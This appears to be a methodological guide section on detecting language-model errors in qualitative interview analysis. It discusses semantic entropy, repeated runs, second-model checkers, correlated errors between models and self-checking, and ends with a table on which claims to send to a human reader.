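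Some anachronisms don't depend on any particular word. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) asked six models to use 702 quotations, mostly in German and dated between 1500 and 2000, to rate how warm or cold months had been, from −3 to +3 relative to what was normal for the place. Climate historians had already rated the same months. All six models rated months before about 1800 too cold and later months too warm. Compared with the historians' ratings, the models added 0.13 to 0.34 points of warming per century, or 0.4 to 1.0 points over three centuries.

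An overall score would have hidden this. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a simple method based on word frequencies produced ratings that correlated equally well with the historians', but Gemini's average error was about twice as large. A team comparing periods therefore needs to check a sample from each, as it does when comparing groups of interviewees.

Creanga and Dinu suspect that the trend reflects an assumption in the models that the world has been getting warmer. When they removed explicit dates from the quotations and retested four of the models, the trend hardly changed. But the old spelling remained, so the models could still have inferred roughly when a text was written. The cause therefore remains uncertain, and deleting a document's dates is not enough to stop present-day assumptions from affecting a model's reading of it.

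## Repeated runs, uncertainty scores and second models as error detectors

Reading passages in context takes hours, so it would help if software could pick out the ones most likely to contain an error. One way is to ask a model the same question several times. If the answer is in the interview, the model should find it each time, but if it is guessing, its guesses may differ. Another way is to have a second model compare each claim with its source.

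### Measuring how much the answers vary

Suppose an analyst asks a model how long care worker 3 has been in the job, which the interview never mentions. She asks ten times, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The model answers about five years seven times and more than ten years twice, and once it answers that the interview doesn't mention it.

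Semantic entropy turns this spread into a number. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of hallucination detectors, describes a calculation with four steps:

1. Ask the question *K* times, at a temperature above zero so that the answers can differ.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another makes this decision.
3. Divide the size of each group by *K* to get its share, *p*.
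4. Calculate *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, adding up over the groups.

Groups of 7, 2 and 1 answers have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so *H* = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With ten answers, the score ranges from 0, when all agree, to ln 10 = 2.30, when all differ. Grouping by meaning matters because "about five years" and "five years or so" differ in wording but not in meaning.

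The score shows that the question needs checking, but not which answer is right. Here the right answer came up only once, so a majority vote would result in a made-up answer.

If all ten answers had been five years, there would be one group with a share of 1, and the score would be −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten identical correct answers would score 0 too. Too few runs can also produce a misleading score of 0. If the model gives the answer five years 70 percent of the time, there is a 17 percent chance that five runs will all give that answer, and a 3 percent chance that ten runs will.

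### How semantic entropy has held up

Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, an uncertainty score, in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the 2024 paper showed that the score can detect confabulations, a subset of hallucinations, and that it also works on new kinds of question. Confabulations here are arbitrary wrong answers, so they tend to change between runs. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that comparing samples misses errors a model makes consistently.

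Later tests have been less encouraging. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and five samples per question. It measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, which is 50 percent for guessing. The table compares semantic entropy with a version of SelfCheckGPT that tests whether the other samples support or contradict the main answer.

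| Task | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 59–66% | 63–74% |
| Writing from retrieved documents | 51–61% | 61–71% |
| Summarising | 52–56% | 59–70% |

Semantic entropy was barely better than guessing on summarising, the closest of these tasks to writing up interviews. One likely reason is that two long summaries rarely imply each other completely, so the method puts almost every summary in its own group. An analyst using the method should therefore apply it to short, specific questions rather than whole reports.

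The training that turns a model into an assistant may make its errors more consistent. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models before and after this training, using 22,267 factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. Wrong answers that the model gave a probability of at least 95 percent became 10 to 35 times as common after the training. When the team sampled ten more answers to each of those questions, 68.4 percent of the errors came back identical. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.51, below the 0.59 to 0.66 that Li and colleagues measured on question answering, also with models trained as assistants. Huang and colleagues sampled at a lower temperature, which leaves less room for variation and may explain part of the difference.

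Errors that build on earlier errors are harder to detect. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), semantic entropy was about 30 percent lower for fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than for the first one in a response, even though there were nearly four times as many of the later ones. Once a model has falsely written that care worker 3 used to be a nurse, a sentence about her years on the ward follows naturally. Asking about each claim in a fresh conversation keeps the first fabrication from shaping the next answer.

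Newer methods try to detect errors more reliably or with less computation. *BEACON* (2026) combines semantic entropy with 30 other measures and raises AUROC from 0.60 to 0.82 in its best run. Semantic entropy probes estimate the score from a model's internal activity during a single answer, but chat products don't give access to that activity. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains models to give more varied answers. Researchers can't assume that any of these methods works on interviews without testing it.

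### Right once and right every time

Even the best current models can be right on one try and wrong on the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The tasks come in families of four close variants, and each model tried every task six times. The top five models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. When a family counted as correct only if all 16 answers were right, four for each variant, their average fell to 86 percent.

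If errors occurred at random, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61 percent of the time. The models did better because their errors clustered on particular tasks. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model got wrong in all six runs, and repetition alone would never reveal those errors.

Rewording a question may reveal more errors than repeating it. Among the top 12 models, 61 to 85 percent of the four-question families with any error had errors on just one variant, with the other three answered correctly every time. An analyst could therefore ask the model how long care worker 3 has been in the job, when she started, and what she did before. But the benefit for interviews is uncertain, because the variants in the test sometimes changed details as well as wording, and 73 percent of the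 wrong answers involved misreading an image.

Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time for 77 percent of the questions, and that answer was wrong for 48 percent of those questions. It was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. The models date from 2025 and answered without a source text.

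When a model codes the same qualitative data repeatedly, the consistency of its results varies between studies. In *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa ranged from 0.36 to 0.47 over ten runs of the same prompt, so a team that reported only one run could have published either figure. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026) ran GPT 5.2 twice over 23 interview transcripts, and the two runs agreed every time on whether each of three codes was present. That agreement shows the procedure is stable, but a model can still misapply a code in the same way in every run.

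### Asking a second model

A second model can check a claim against its source, which comparing runs never does. The first step is to split the analysis into claims small enough to be right or wrong on their own. For example, "Care worker 3 stays to talk with Mrs Hale and logs it as medication so that her manager won't find out" contains three:

| Claim | Do passages 03-042 to 03-044 support it? |
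|---|---|
| She stays to talk with Mrs Hale. | Yes |
| She logs it as medication. | Yes |
| She does this so that her manager won't find out. | No, she gives no reason for the label |

The checker then receives one claim at a time, with the cited passages and enough of the surrounding interview to show who is speaking and what the question was. A suitable prompt, which borrows its main rule from the instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), might read:

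> Use only the passages below. Answer "supported" if they establish the whole claim, "contradicted" if they conflict with any part of it, and "not established" otherwise. Quote the words that decide the answer.

Some common rules for checkers are too lenient for interpretive work. Under the instructions in *RankJudge* (2026), a checker counts reasonable inferences as supported, so it could pass the claim about the manager. It also skips most claims that something is absent, which is reasonable because no single passage can show that none of the care workers mentions a union.

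LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks systems on how well they judge whether a document supports a claim. Hobbs and Hinson report in *GauntletScore* (2026) that the best systems reach about 79.5 percent balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch. Their own system, which their company sells, combines three models. It accepts 82 percent of supported claims and catches 77 percent of unsupported ones. One of the three models used alone accepts 89 percent but catches only 67 percent.

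The results are worse on MediaSum, a set of summaries of broadcast interviews. The combined system catches 58 percent of the unsupported claims there, and two of its models catch 47 and 43 percent when used alone. Suppose a report on the home-care interviews makes 200 claims, 20 of them unsupported. At its MediaSum rates, the combined system would flag about 28 claims, 12 of them correctly. About eight of the 172 unflagged claims would still be unsupported, so the error rate would fall from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

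Splitting a text into sentences helps a checker find unsupported claims. On news summaries of several sentences, the combined system caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its models, reading each summary whole, caught 21. Of the 15 summaries that only the combined system judged correctly, it got eight right because it read one sentence at a time. A team should still test its own checker on claims that people have labelled, because none of these datasets contains interpretive themes.

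### Whether two models make the same mistakes

Adding another checker helps most when the two miss different errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each checker accepts 40 percent of the false claims and their errors are unrelated, both accept 16 percent. In the team's tests of 15 open models, the correlation between the models' answers averaged about 0.25, which raises the figure to 22 percent. At that rate, one checker would miss eight of 20 false claims, and the pair would miss about four if a rejection by either were enough to flag a claim. The pair would also flag more sound claims.

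People often recommend choosing a second model from a different company. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' internal activity to judge claims, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim barely changed, from 9.8 percent within families to 8.9 percent across them. With another method of reading the same activity, that rate was slightly higher across families. The second model's accuracy therefore matters more than who made it.

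Voting among many models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model had the right answer. The problem may grow as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models share more of their errors.

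Agreement is more informative when both models are confident and are given the source. In the test by Hobbs and Hinson, two models confidently agreed that a claim was supported in about a fifth of cases, and they were right in 98.7 percent of those cases. In the legal test, the models presumably shared errors learned in training. Such errors matter less when the answer is in the passage, but they could still matter for a historical text. If both models associate "enthusiast" mainly with its modern sense, they would probably misread the bishop's complaint in the same way.

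Contradictions can expose some shared errors without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventty-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventty-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. This test works only when exactly one claim can be true. Interviews can support both "Care workers hide conversation from their managers" and "Managers know about the conversation", since different care workers may say different things, so a checker that accepts both may be correct.

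### Prompts that make a model check itself

Some researchers have a model check its own work. Adeseye, Isoaho and Mohammad (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of LLM Hallucination Reduction Strategies for Reliable Qualitative Analysis*, examined the causes of 12 types of hallucination. To reduce hallucinations, they refined the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request), filtered out noise and processed transcripts in controlled batches.

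In Adeseye and colleagues' study of Llama 3.1 8B, self-checking cut the uncompressed model's unsupported statements from 22 to 9 percent for non-experts' interviews and from 2 to 1 percent for experts' interviews. The process stops when a pass finds nothing to remove or two passes give the same output. For 93 percent of the transcripts, it stopped within two cycles.

The first pass accounted for about 71 percent of the improvement, and the whole procedure added about 35 percent to the running time. One pass is therefore quick enough to try, but the size of the benefit is doubtful for three reasons. The differences between experts and non-experts are implausibly regular. The share of important keywords missing from the output fell from 24 to 11 percent for non-experts, even though the checking prompt forbids adding content and deleting items can't restore missing ones. The runs with checking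 also used a redesigned prompt, which may have caused some of the improvement.

Self-checking is most useful for claims that the model can compare directly with the text, and less useful for interpretations. If the model took "It's fine, you get used to it" as a sign that the care worker likes the tablet, it may well accept the same reading when it checks. For quotations, an exact search of the transcript is more reliable than self-checking and takes less computation.

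### When the variation comes from the text

Suppose the analyst asks the model ten times what the care worker means by "It's fine, you get used to it". The model answers seven times that she is resigned, twice that she is quietly proud of getting round the schedule, and once that she is being ironic. The semantic entropy is 0.80, the same as for the invented years of service. But here the answers vary because the sentence is ambiguous, and all three readings are worth considering.

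The analyst can tell the two situations apart by asking the model, in each run, to quote the words it relies on. Nothing in the interview supports five years or ten, but each reading of "It's fine" can have some support, such as "Well" for irony or "anyway" for pride. If the runs cite real passages and still differ, the interview supports more than one reading at that point, and she should look for evidence elsewhere in it.

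Small q researchers may settle such a case by tightening the codebook, but researchers who follow Braun and Clarke may have no reason to settle it. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of security analysts, the team treated coding as interpretation rather than a search for consensus, so they calculated no agreement score.

Automatic filters can remove these differences before anyone sees them. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) runs an analysis six times and keeps the themes that appear in at least half of the runs. This removes inventions that occur only once, but it would also remove the ironic reading. Researchers doing a Big Q study would do better to list the rare themes separately and check the passages behind them.

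Ten runs of one model also share the same training, so they can't substitute for ten readers. If all ten return "resigned", the analyst has learned which reading that model is most likely to produce. A colleague who has worked in home care might interpret the same words differently.

### What to send to a human reader

These tools work best for deciding what to read first. An analyst could use them as follows:

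| What the tools report | What a person should do |
|---|---|
| Answers differ and cite no passage that settles the question | Search the interview, and delete the claim if nothing supports it |
| Answers differ and each cites real words | Read the whole exchange and compare the readings |
| A checker answers "contradicted" or "not established" | Read the cited passages, then correct the claim or overrule the checker |
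| Two checkers disagree | Read the passages without taking a majority vote |
| Everything agrees, and the report prints the claim or a theme depends on it | Read the passages anyway |
| Everything agrees, and the claim is routine | Read a random sample |

Sampling the claims that the checker passed matters because it can pass unsupported ones. In the example with 200 claims, the checker passed 172, of which about eight were unsupported. A random sample of 59 from the 172 would include about three of those eight, enough for the analyst to see that the rest of the 172 need reading too.

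Repeated runs, uncertainty scores and second models cannot show that an analysis is complete, even when combined. If the analysis leaves out interview 7, a second model given only the cited passages cannot detect the omission, and repeated runs may leave out the same interview every time. Agreement also cannot establish that an interpretation is correct. Even if every run and every checker supports the claim that care workers hide conversation from their managers, someone still has to check it against what the care workers said about their managers.
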